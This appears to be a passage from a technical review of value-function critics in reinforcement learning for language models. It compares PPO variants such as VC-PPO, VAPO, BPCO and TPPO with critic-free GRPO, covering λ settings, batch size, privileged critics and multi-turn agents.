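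The group's mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the question's value, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out for a close relative of GRPO. GRPO therefore still estimates one value per question, but it no longer estimates values at later tokens. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. A critic that has learned from other questions could still separate better steps from worse ones in such a group.

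GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and how much this hurts training may depend on how long the response is. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 responses per question, each with at most 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. That training used 16 responses per question, and the token limit rose from 32,768 to 65,536, so a single advantage value could apply to up to 64 times as many tokens as in *DeepSeekMath*.

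*DeepSeekMath* reports evidence that finer feedback helps even on short responses. In one variant, a process reward model scored each step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on two benchmarks than one trained with a single score per response. Many researchers have since looked for other ways to divide the credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers 56 methods whose main purpose is credit assignment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes recent work as an effort to improve on GRPO's uniform credit.

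### DeepSeek's objections: cost and prediction

One of the two reasons *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives for preferring GRPO is that a critic about as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and computing time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic's memory at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, including what the optimiser stores. The critic also has to process every response once to make its predictions and again to learn from the results. GRPO needs no critic, but it has to sample several responses to every problem. Many PPO users do that too, so it often adds no computation.

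DeepSeek's other reason is that the final reward is hard to predict from part of a response. The critic usually learns only from outcomes, and in a long reasoning trace the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Patel raised the same doubt with Sutskever. Value remains well defined when a model backtracks, but the critic has to learn how good the model is at finding its own mistakes, and that ability changes during training.

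DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH using a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1, which suggests that much of the problem at 0.95 came from relying on the critic's later predictions. DeepSeek concluded that PPO can match GRPO but needs more tuning, and that GRPO is more practical for large models on a limited budget.

PPO and GRPO also often differ in how they penalize the model for drifting from the reference model. PPO implementations commonly subtract a small penalty from the reward at every token. Longer responses collect more of these penalties, which can discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss instead. If a comparison doesn't control for this difference, researchers may blame the critic for short responses that the penalty caused.

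R1-Zero's results were the most persuasive argument for doing without a critic. During training with GRPO, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and included more checking and revision. This showed that a critic was unnecessary for strong results at the time, but it didn't show whether a good critic would have produced them sooner.

### Kimi's objection: wrong turns can be useful

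*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), by the Moonshot AI team that trained the reasoning model of that name, suggests a more fundamental objection, that even a perfect value function might be harmful. Suppose a model has written part of a solution and can continue with either of two steps. One leads directly to the right answer, and the other contains an error. A perfect value function rates the second step lower, so training makes it less likely. But the team considers such steps extremely valuable, because a model can learn to work by trial and error when it makes an error, recovers and reaches the right answer. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce the whole sequence.

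The definition of $V$ resolves much of this. $V$ already accounts for the recoveries the policy is likely to make, so an error the policy usually corrects lowers $V$ only slightly. The recovery also gets its own credit. Noticing the double counting has an advantage of 0.625 at λ = 0 and 0.875 at λ = 1. Subtracting the group's mean from the final score gives it 0.625, so the critic gives it at least as much credit.

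Training on final scores also penalizes the wrong turn on average. In the counting problem, the average advantage of the wrong addition is −0.25 with or without a critic. Kimi k1.5's training uses the final score minus the mean score of several responses, so on average it also discourages errors that lower the chance of success. This is hard to see in a successful attempt because all of its tokens, including the error, receive credit.

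The objection is stronger against a learned critic than against a perfect one. If the policy has recently become better at recovering, a critic that learned mainly from older attempts will underrate texts that contain mistakes, and training at λ below 1 will then punish wrong turns more than it should. Noise could also help exploration in a short run, if a few lucky recoveries reinforce the habit of checking before the average penalty takes effect. Unlucky failures could just as easily suppress that habit. Neither $V$ nor a reward for the final answer accounts for what the policy might learn from practising recovery, because both measure only how the current attempt ends.

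The Kimi k1.5 paper presents the argument as a hypothesis. The model scored 77.5 on AIME 2024. Like R1-Zero's result, this shows that a model of that period could reason well after training without a critic.

The Kimi k1.5 team's method also applies the identity from the previous section. Its loss compares $r - \tau \log Z$ with $\tau$ times the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the new and old policies. $\tau \log Z$ is the soft value of the question. The team estimates it from sampled responses, and reports that the plain average of the responses' rewards also works well. So the method, like GRPO, estimates a value for each question but not for later points in the response.

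### Checking a critic against sampled continuations

While training DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how well a critic predicts success from partial text. At each reasoning step, they computed a reference value from 256 continuations and compared it with the estimates from PPO's critic and from *VinePPO*, their version of PPO that replaces the critic with nine sampled continuations.

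An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while that of the nine-sample estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training. The critic also made systematic errors, often rating hopeless positions as good and good ones as hopeless.

In a second test, closer to what credit assignment requires, the critic had to identify the highest-value step among five sampled from the same starting point. A random choice is right 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. The nine-sample estimates usually identified the best step, so the differences were large enough to detect.

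The critic had scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for. Its score was between 0.7 and 0.9. One possible explanation is that a critic can score well by learning which problems are easy and which are hard. It would then provide a good baseline for each problem but be nearly useless for comparing two steps within the same problem.

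The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where prediction should be easier. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied text later. The sampled estimates became more accurate towards the end because the policy's continuations from there mostly had the same outcome.

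*VinePPO* then measured the benefit of better estimates by keeping the settings tuned for PPO and changing only the advantages. It had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a larger lead on the harder MATH. Although each round took longer, the 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about 36% of the updates and 66% of the time that PPO needed. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 11% and 33%. At the same accuracy on training problems, *VinePPO* was also more accurate on new ones. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three and then nine.

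This is good evidence that accurate values at intermediate steps improve training, and that an ordinary critic did not provide them. However, the models wrote conventional worked solutions, not the long traces full of revisions that DeepSeek and the Kimi Team were concerned about.

### Why PPO collapsed on long traces

Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, studied those longer traces in early 2025. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, a few dozen examples of the format and then trained it with standard PPO. Its responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME fell. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, final accuracy was 5.6% with PPO and 35.8% with GRPO. The program that checked the answers did not reward or penalize length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

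The researchers found one fault in the critic's starting weights. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks read a response and output a number. But a reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones low scores because they are unfinished. Suppose the critic's prediction rises steadily from −0.5 near the start of every response to 0.5 at the end. Almost every token then has a positive TD error, whether or not it helped. A token's advantage adds up the errors from that token onward, so early tokens get larger advantages than late ones. The researchers observed this pattern in their runs and argue that it led the model to write shorter responses.

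A poor critic does more harm in language-model training than in most games, because a language model starts with useful reasoning habits from earlier training, and a few rounds of wrong advantage estimates can destroy them. Reinforcement learning for games often starts with a random policy, which has no learned behavior to damage.

The other fault was the value of λ. The final TD error, which contains the actual score, has a weight of $\lambda^k$ for a token $k$ steps earlier. At λ = 0.95, that weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 steps earlier and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 steps earlier. Each token's training signal therefore effectively comes from the next 20 or so TD errors, and for nearly every token in a long trace, those errors reflect the critic's predictions rather than the actual score.

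This fading would do no harm if the critic were perfect, because each TD error would already contain the right information. But at λ = 0.95, the final reward's influence on the critic's training targets fades in the same way. For most of the trace, the critic is trained to match its own predictions from slightly later in the trace, so its early mistakes can last a long time.

### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

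The ByteDance researchers corrected the critic's starting weights by training it before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic to predict the responses' actual scores. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the quick phase as learning the right range of scores and the slow phase as learning which texts are promising. The slow phase mattered for the policy's accuracy. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. The drop at 150 may be a sign of overfitting. With a pretrained critic, the model's responses no longer got shorter.

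To stop the fading, they gave the critic and the policy different values of λ. The critic always used λ = 1 and so learned from actual scores. For the policy, they tried four values:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The drop at λ = 1 suggests that the policy gained from relying partly on the critic once the critic was good enough. (The paper argues that plugging in any value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true of the prediction subtracted at the current token, but below λ = 1 the later predictions remain in the formula, and errors in those do bias it.)

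The corrected algorithm, VC-PPO, scored 41.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With twice that limit, they scored 48.8% and 38.9% respectively. On graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, the two were within a point of each other, so the gain was confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

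### Plain PPO with λ = 1

In the same month, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented a simpler solution in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with standard PPO, set λ to 1 and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their critic started from the same base model as the policy, but with a random output layer, so its first predictions were meaningless. At λ = 1, those predictions could add noise to the policy's updates but not bias them. The researchers updated the critic 12 times for every policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate.

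The 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% for the same base model trained with its R1-Zero method, and the two models scored within a point of each other on a set of MATH problems and on graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many training steps, but the amount of work in a step can vary. Each of their steps used 8,192 responses, while the batch size for R1-Zero itself was 512, so the step counts don't show that their method was ten times as efficient. The scores do show that PPO with a critic could match a critic-free method on long traces.

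Hu and colleagues also compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 the reward rose quickly and stayed stable, while at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated. This seems to contradict the ByteDance table, where λ = 1 did worst, but that table varies only the policy's λ. Most PPO software uses one λ for both the policy and the critic's targets, so raising it would also have corrected the critic. The same probably happened in DeepSeek's comparison. Hu and colleagues also averaged each policy update over thousands of responses, which makes the extra noise at λ = 1 easier to tolerate.

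At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's predicted value at that point, so the critic cannot separate a mistake from the recovery that made up for it within a single attempt. Its role is limited to providing a better baseline than GRPO's group average, which may explain why the benchmark results were so close.

### A λ that adapts to length

ByteDance's next algorithm relied on the critic much more. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept critic pretraining and the critic's λ of 1, and set the policy's λ according to the length of the response, $l$:

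$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The sum of the weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ is then about $\alpha l$, so each token's advantage estimate depends mainly on the TD errors in the next 5% of the response. A response of 400 tokens gets the usual λ of 0.95, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998.

This widens the range over which a token receives credit in a long response, but the final score still has almost no direct effect on the early tokens. For the first token, the weight of the last TD error is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, regardless of the response's length. The weight exceeds 0.05 only for tokens in about the last 15% of the response. Before that, the policy learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. *VAPO* is therefore a harder test of a learned critic than *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

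Trained this way, Qwen2.5-32B scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, a leading result for that base model in April 2025. DAPO, a critic-free method that builds on GRPO, had reached 50%, and *VAPO* matched that in 60% of DAPO's training steps. The researchers repeated the full training three times and got scores of 60 to 61 without a collapse. They also removed each of their seven changes to PPO in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
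|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| λ that adapts to length | 45 |
| Higher upper limit in clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in a batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per problem | 55 |

The three largest drops come from removing the changes to the critic and to λ. Without critic pretraining, the model collapsed much as it did under standard PPO, which scored 5. The higher clipping limit also helps, because it lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and so keeps the model's attempts varied. Weighting all tokens equally helps by stopping long responses from counting less per token than short ones. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of five or six points amount to less than two problems and deserve less confidence.

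These removals show that PPO needs a critic that works well, but they do not measure how much a critic improves on a critic-free method. The clipping limit and the token weighting came from DAPO, and sampling several responses per problem came from GRPO. The extra imitation came from an older method, self-imitation learning. Without it the score was 54, which cuts the lead over DAPO from ten points to four. The researchers did not run the full recipe with a group average in place of the critic, so their results do not show how much of the lead came from the critic.

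## Controlled comparisons of training with and without a critic

*VAPO* did not test the effect of replacing only the critic with a group average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) did, across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Within each task, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same update rule and number of responses per update. PPO used one response per problem, while GRPO used up to 16. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up when batches were large. This pattern was easy to miss in earlier comparisons because each used a single batch size, such as 512 responses for *VAPO* and 128 for single-rollout asynchronous optimization, a newer critic-based method.

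The researchers varied the batch size, the task and how much PPO relied on its critic, which they controlled through the setting α in *VAPO*'s length-adaptive λ. At α = 0.1, the actual score has a weight of only about 0.00005 in the first token's advantage, so almost all the signal there comes from the critic. The weight rises to 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.51 at α = 1.5.

Two of the tasks were simulated control problems from Gymnasium. In Pendulum the policy swings up a pole, and in HalfCheetah it moves a jointed runner forward. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and were scored once, at the end, as in most language-model training. In the mathematics task, Qwen2.5-3B wrote solutions of up to 4,096 tokens to problems from DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000. In the terminal task, Qwen3.5-4B issued shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked the final state of the machine.

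### Bias and noise in the gradient's direction

A batch's estimate of the policy gradient is noisy because it depends on which responses the model happened to write. Averaging over more responses reduces this noise but not bias, the error that would remain even with infinitely many responses. A critic adds bias when λ is below 1, and GRPO avoids this bias because it has no critic.

Common optimisers take steps of roughly the same size whether the estimated gradient is long or short, so Wei and colleagues studied its direction. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, which is 1 if both point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between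 the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term, but the cosine can never rise above $c$. Suppose a method with a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, and one without has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$:

| Responses per update | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2,167 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

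With 100 responses, noise is the main problem and the critic helps. With 10,000, the critic's bias is the main problem. The curves cross at

$$B^* = \frac{c_1^2\,\nu_2 - c_2^2\,\nu_1}{c_2^2 - c_1^2}$$

where 1 is the method with the critic and 2 the method without. Relying less on the critic brings $c_1$ closer to 1, so the denominator shrinks and the crossing point can move to much larger batches.

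The researchers checked this formula in the control tasks, where they could simulate about two million episodes from a single version of the policy, enough to measure the true gradient almost exactly. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from very large batches, then predicted the cosine at smaller ones. The median prediction error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO after the first 500 updates, and it had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The critic therefore added some bias but usually reduced noise. The formula applies less directly to the language models, because their optimiser adapts its steps in other ways and their updates sometimes used responses from a slightly older policy.

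### Why noise can grow with length

The simplest estimate of the policy gradient from one response is the response's score times the sum of $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $X_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. Given the text so far, $X_t$ averages zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities add up to 1. The sum therefore behaves like a random walk, and its average squared length is the sum of the average squared lengths of its steps.

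If no step's average squared length exceeds $C$, the whole sum's is at most $CH$. Multiplying by a score between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. This gives

$$\nu \le \frac{CH}{\lVert g \rVert^2} - 1$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. A response twice as long contains twice as many random choices but still earns one score. Unless the true gradient also grows, training may need twice as many responses to get an equally reliable direction.

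This is only an upper bound, and it doesn't cover GRPO's group average or PPO's critic, but the measurements followed it fairly closely. When episodes grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's noise scale was also 4 to 11 times Pendulum's at the same episode length. Its policy controls six joints instead of one, which may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ in physics and rewards.

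### Results by batch size

PPO outperformed GRPO at the smallest batch size in every control task except the easiest, Pendulum with 5-action episodes. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. In Pendulum, it led PPO with heavy reliance on the critic (α = 0.1) at all batch sizes from 4 up with 5-action episodes, from 256 up with 25 actions, and from 65,536 up with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200-action episodes, PPO with lighter reliance on the critic still led at the largest batch size.

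The mathematics runs followed the same pattern with smaller differences. These scores are averages over five benchmarks and three training runs, starting from 20.0 for the untrained model:

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
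| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With α = 0.1, PPO had fallen behind GRPO by the time the batch size reached 1,024, as one would expect if the critic's bias limited it. When PPO relied less on the critic, it ended level with GRPO. This may help explain why *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which averaged over thousands of responses and used λ = 1, scored about the same as a model trained without a critic.

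The critic helped more in the terminal task, where the untrained model scored 18.0:

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The estimate includes the critic's training during the run but not its pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours that all the PPO runs shared. Even if only one run used the pretraining, PPO would take less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. With 2,048 responses per update, all three methods scored about the same, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing time than PPO.

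Wei and colleagues trained each terminal configuration only once. They repeated the evaluation eight times, which shows how much one trained model's scores vary but not how much a second training run would differ. Every run lasted 200 updates. GRPO with small batches might have caught up if the computation it saved had been used for more updates.

The critic's predictions may not account for the whole gap at small batches. Because GRPO made 16 attempts at each task, an update with 128 responses covered only 8 tasks, while PPO's covered 128. Over the full run, GRPO could train on at most 1,600 of the roughly 14,000 training tasks. Comparing attempts in groups does limit task coverage, but even a method with a very crude critic would avoid this limit.

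In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. Using the critic to distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt therefore added almost nothing to scores on these tasks.

### A critic that reads other attempts

A critic has to be much more accurate to judge individual steps, and it can be if it is a privileged critic, meaning one that sees information hidden from the policy. In Manvi and colleagues' in-context value learning, the critic reads up to 32 graded attempts by the same model at the same problem before it judges a partial attempt. The average score of those attempts gives it a good estimate of the value at the start. It can also compare the partial attempt with the others to see which approaches tend to work and where the model usually makes mistakes. A reference answer would show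 the critic what counts as correct, but not what the policy is likely to do next.

The critic's input must not include the rest of the attempt it is evaluating, or that attempt's score. If it did, the critic's most accurate prediction at every token would be the final score. In the counting problem, it would predict 1 throughout the successful attempt, even just after the wrong addition. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Even partial information about either would bias the gradient, because subtracting a prediction from the score leaves the gradient unbiased only if the prediction does not depend on which token the policy is about to choose. The critic can use the other attempts because the model wrote them independently of this one.

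Manvi and colleagues confirmed the problem by training a critic that was given both the attempt and its score. Its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions on new attempts did not correlate with those of the in-context critic. The correlation with the in-context critic was 0.70 for a critic given only the reference answer and 0.57 for one given no extra information.

They also compared the critics' predictions with success rates measured from eight continuations, at nine points in each of 16 attempts. In the middle third of an attempt, the ordinary critic's squared error was 0.29 and the in-context critic's was 0.12. The ordinary critic was therefore worse there than always predicting 0.5, which would give an error of at most 0.25. The prediction loss fell roughly as the number of example attempts to the power −0.16, so doubling the number reduced the loss by about 10%.

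The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with each critic at two values of λ:

| Training method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48% | 45.55% |
| GRPO | 18.96% | 58.05% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% | 55.08% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% | 47.81% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% | 57.42% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27% | 70.31% |

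At λ = 0, where PPO relies completely on the critic, the ordinary critic lost most of its benefit, while the in-context critic produced the best scores in the table. This supports Sutskever's argument that a value function can speed up learning by scoring steps directly. At λ = 0.99, the in-context critic made little difference because most of the signal came from the final score.

The experiment was short, using one small model and 1,024 new attempts for policy training, one for each of 1,024 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The researchers trained the critic beforehand, froze it, and computed its predictions for these attempts once. In a longer run, a frozen critic's estimates would become less accurate as the policy changed.

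The critic had also learned from a much larger set of older attempts, 32 for each problem in DeepScaleR and two other datasets, or about 1.3 million for DeepScaleR alone. GRPO trained only on the 1,024 new attempts. Imitating the correct older attempts raised AIME accuracy only to 13.02%, so the old data did not help much by itself. A GRPO run that could sample as many attempts in total would be a harder test of whether the critic is worth the computation it requires.

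### When better predictions improve the policy

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested privileged critics at λ = 1, where the extra information can only reduce noise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of task. In Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. In CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's input or output, the critic received the three other graded attempts. In Sudoku, where the model fills one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid.

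Training with the privileged critic produced higher reward than training with an ordinary critic in all four experiments, two of which used Reasoning Gym. It also beat training with GRPO's group average in every experiment that included that comparison. The largest gain over the ordinary critic was in Sudoku. To judge an early move, an ordinary critic has to determine whether a partly filled grid can still be completed, which takes much of the work of solving it. The privileged critic has the solution, so it only has to compare the partly filled grid with the completed one.

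These rewards were measured during training, so they do not show how well the models would do on new tasks. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because the researchers matched the number of attempts but not the hardware. In Reasoning Gym, for example, GRPO used two eight-GPU machines and the critic methods used four. The ordinary and privileged critics used the same hardware, so the gain from the extra information is better established than the gain over GRPO.

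Wei and colleagues found no such gain in mathematics. Their critics were also given the reference answer and a worked solution. Without this privileged information, the critic predicted much less of the variation in scores, especially late in a response, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed. With α = 1.5, accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size tested. The critics with and without the information were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, where most of the noise reduction is still to come. This would explain why giving the critic the answer helped less in mathematics than in Sudoku, where the solved grid is useful from the first move.

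The amount of training data may also matter. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) gave the critic the reference answer while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 1,460 training problems, this made accuracy on AIME 2025 rise faster but begin to fall earlier, a sign of overfitting. With about 40,000 problems, it sped up training and improved AIME accuracy. In a third experiment, another model graded open-ended answers against written criteria. Showing those criteria to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy.

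Venkatraman and colleagues also developed a safer way to use an ordinary critic. Their method, TETHER, subtracts a mixture of two predictions from each score:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

$\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$ is the average score of the other attempts at the same problem. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero, and after each batch the training program moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's scores. The new weight applies only to later batches, so no attempt affects its own baseline. TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and a formal theorem-proving task, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

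$\rho$ rose higher in Sudoku than in any other task, even though the ordinary critic did worst there. The critic was apparently useful later in training, but relying on it from the start slowed the policy's early progress. *VAPO* collapsed without critic pretraining, which suggests the same weakness.

### Repairing the ordinary critic

Privileged information is not always available, and several faults in ordinary critics have simpler fixes. Qi and colleagues looked for these faults by training on the 1,460 problems, all of which the starting model could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so a failure would point to a problem in the training method.

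One fault was the critic's unbounded output. When rewards are 0 or 1, the value must lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary critic can predict 1.5 or −0.3. Qi and colleagues passed the output through a function that keeps it in range, which stabilised training. As in VC-PPO, they also trained the critic on actual scores instead of its own later predictions. When it was trained on those predictions, explained variance quickly approached one while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic had helped to create the targets it was predicting, so high explained variance was weak evidence of its accuracy.

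The common practice of dividing all advantages in a batch by their standard deviation was another fault. As the policy learns to solve its training problems, the true advantages shrink, and updates should shrink too. Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the remaining advantages, much of which is noise. Skipping this step reduced overfitting on the small set but made only a modest difference on the larger one.

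The full method, BPCO, also changes PPO's clipping and adapts λ to the response's length. To test the effect of bounded values and unscaled advantages, the researchers compared BPCO with a critic method that lacked only those two changes. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and with two versions of a 30-billion-parameter one. It was also clearly better than a close relative of GRPO that used the same number of responses, both on the 40,000 problems and with one of the larger models. With the other larger model, the two were about equal. These comparisons do not count the critic's extra computation.

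Wei and colleagues' PPO still scaled its advantages in every batch and did not limit the critic's output. Better critics might therefore keep PPO ahead at larger batch sizes than Wei and colleagues found, but no one has repeated their experiments with BPCO across the full set of batch sizes.

The choice of λ also needs more care than most comparisons have given it. DeepSeek, for example, compared only 0.95 and 1. When Venkatraman and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.99989 in Reasoning Gym, the reward improved significantly with both kinds of critic. Even this tiny change reduces the final score's weight to about 40% at the first of 8,192 tokens. A similar change made almost no difference in the control tasks, which limits how far one can generalise from them.

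### Adding up changes in value

A critic can be accurate on average and still make large errors in predicting how the value changes from one step to the next. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated values at nine points in each of about 5,100 responses by running up to 128 continuations from each point. PPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim reduced the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

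Their alternative uses Bayes' rule. Each new token is evidence about whether the attempt will succeed, and it changes the odds of success by a simple ratio:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t} \times \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

In the counting problem, the odds of success start at 3 to 5. The wrong total is about a quarter as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 7. Noticing the double counting multiplies the odds by 21, raising them to 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions.

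The TPPO critic therefore outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. It still learns only from final scores. An ordinary critic predicts each value separately, so unrelated errors at neighbouring tokens can obscure the small difference between those tokens' values. In TPPO, each number affects every later prediction, so the critic can use all of those predictions to learn it.

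Averaged over seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.6% when trained with TPPO, 35.4% with GRPO and 34.6% with PPO. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 45.9%, 38.5% and 37.5%, respectively. TPPO also did better than PPO on coding, with the largest gap, 15.5 points, on LiveCodeBench. Part of that gap arose because PPO lowered the model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%.

The reason TPPO helped so much is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on responses from the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. During full training, TPPO's lead over PPO grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points, but the predictions were still poor. The main experiments also used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline.

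Some of the benefit probably came from keeping predictions between 0 and 1, as in BPCO. The score minus such a prediction always has the right sign, while an out-of-range prediction can make a correct answer look worse than expected. In the researchers' tests, an ordinary critic with a bounded output and TPPO's loss improved on PPO, but TPPO did better still, so the running sum seems to help too.

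### Critics for agents that act in turns

An agent that searches the web or uses tools alternates between writing text and receiving results. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a critic's predictions over 16,323 turns of one search agent's training. In the typical attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in predicted value. This makes sense because a search result can bring new information, while the words of a query mostly carry out a plan the model has already chosen. The figure describes the critic's predictions, not measured success rates.

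Their method, MPO, first computes an advantage for each turn from the critic's predictions at the start of successive turns. The weight of later rewards then shrinks once per turn instead of once per token. These attempts averaged about eight turns, so at λ = 0.95 the last turn's TD error would keep about 70% of its weight in the first turn's advantage. MPO then adjusts the credit of each token within the turn:

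$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{turn}} + \beta\,\big(A_{\text{local}} - \bar{A}_{\text{local}}\big)$$

$A_{\text{local}}$ is a separate estimate computed from TD errors within the turn, and $\bar{A}_{\text{local}}$ is its average over the turn's tokens. The adjustment shifts credit among the turn's tokens without changing their average. Ren and colleagues report consistent gains over strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. MPO also limits policy changes using the probability of the whole turn instead of single tokens, so the gains do not come from better credit assignment alone.

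TD errors are also harder to interpret when an agent uses tools. When an agent sends a search query, the change in value depends on both the query and what the search engine returns. A good query can have a negative TD error because of an unlucky result, so separating the query's quality from luck requires averaging over many attempts.

### What remains after training

A model answering a new question has no critic, no reference answer and no graded attempts, and any attempts it wrote itself would be unscored. The accuracy of a privileged critic is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could judge its own progress. The critic that Wei and colleagues trained without privileged information is a closer comparison. At the last token of a response, when all that remains to predict is whether the answer is right, it explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 97% for the privileged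 critic. The 53% figure comes from one 3-billion-parameter critic on one set of problems, and a stronger model could do better.

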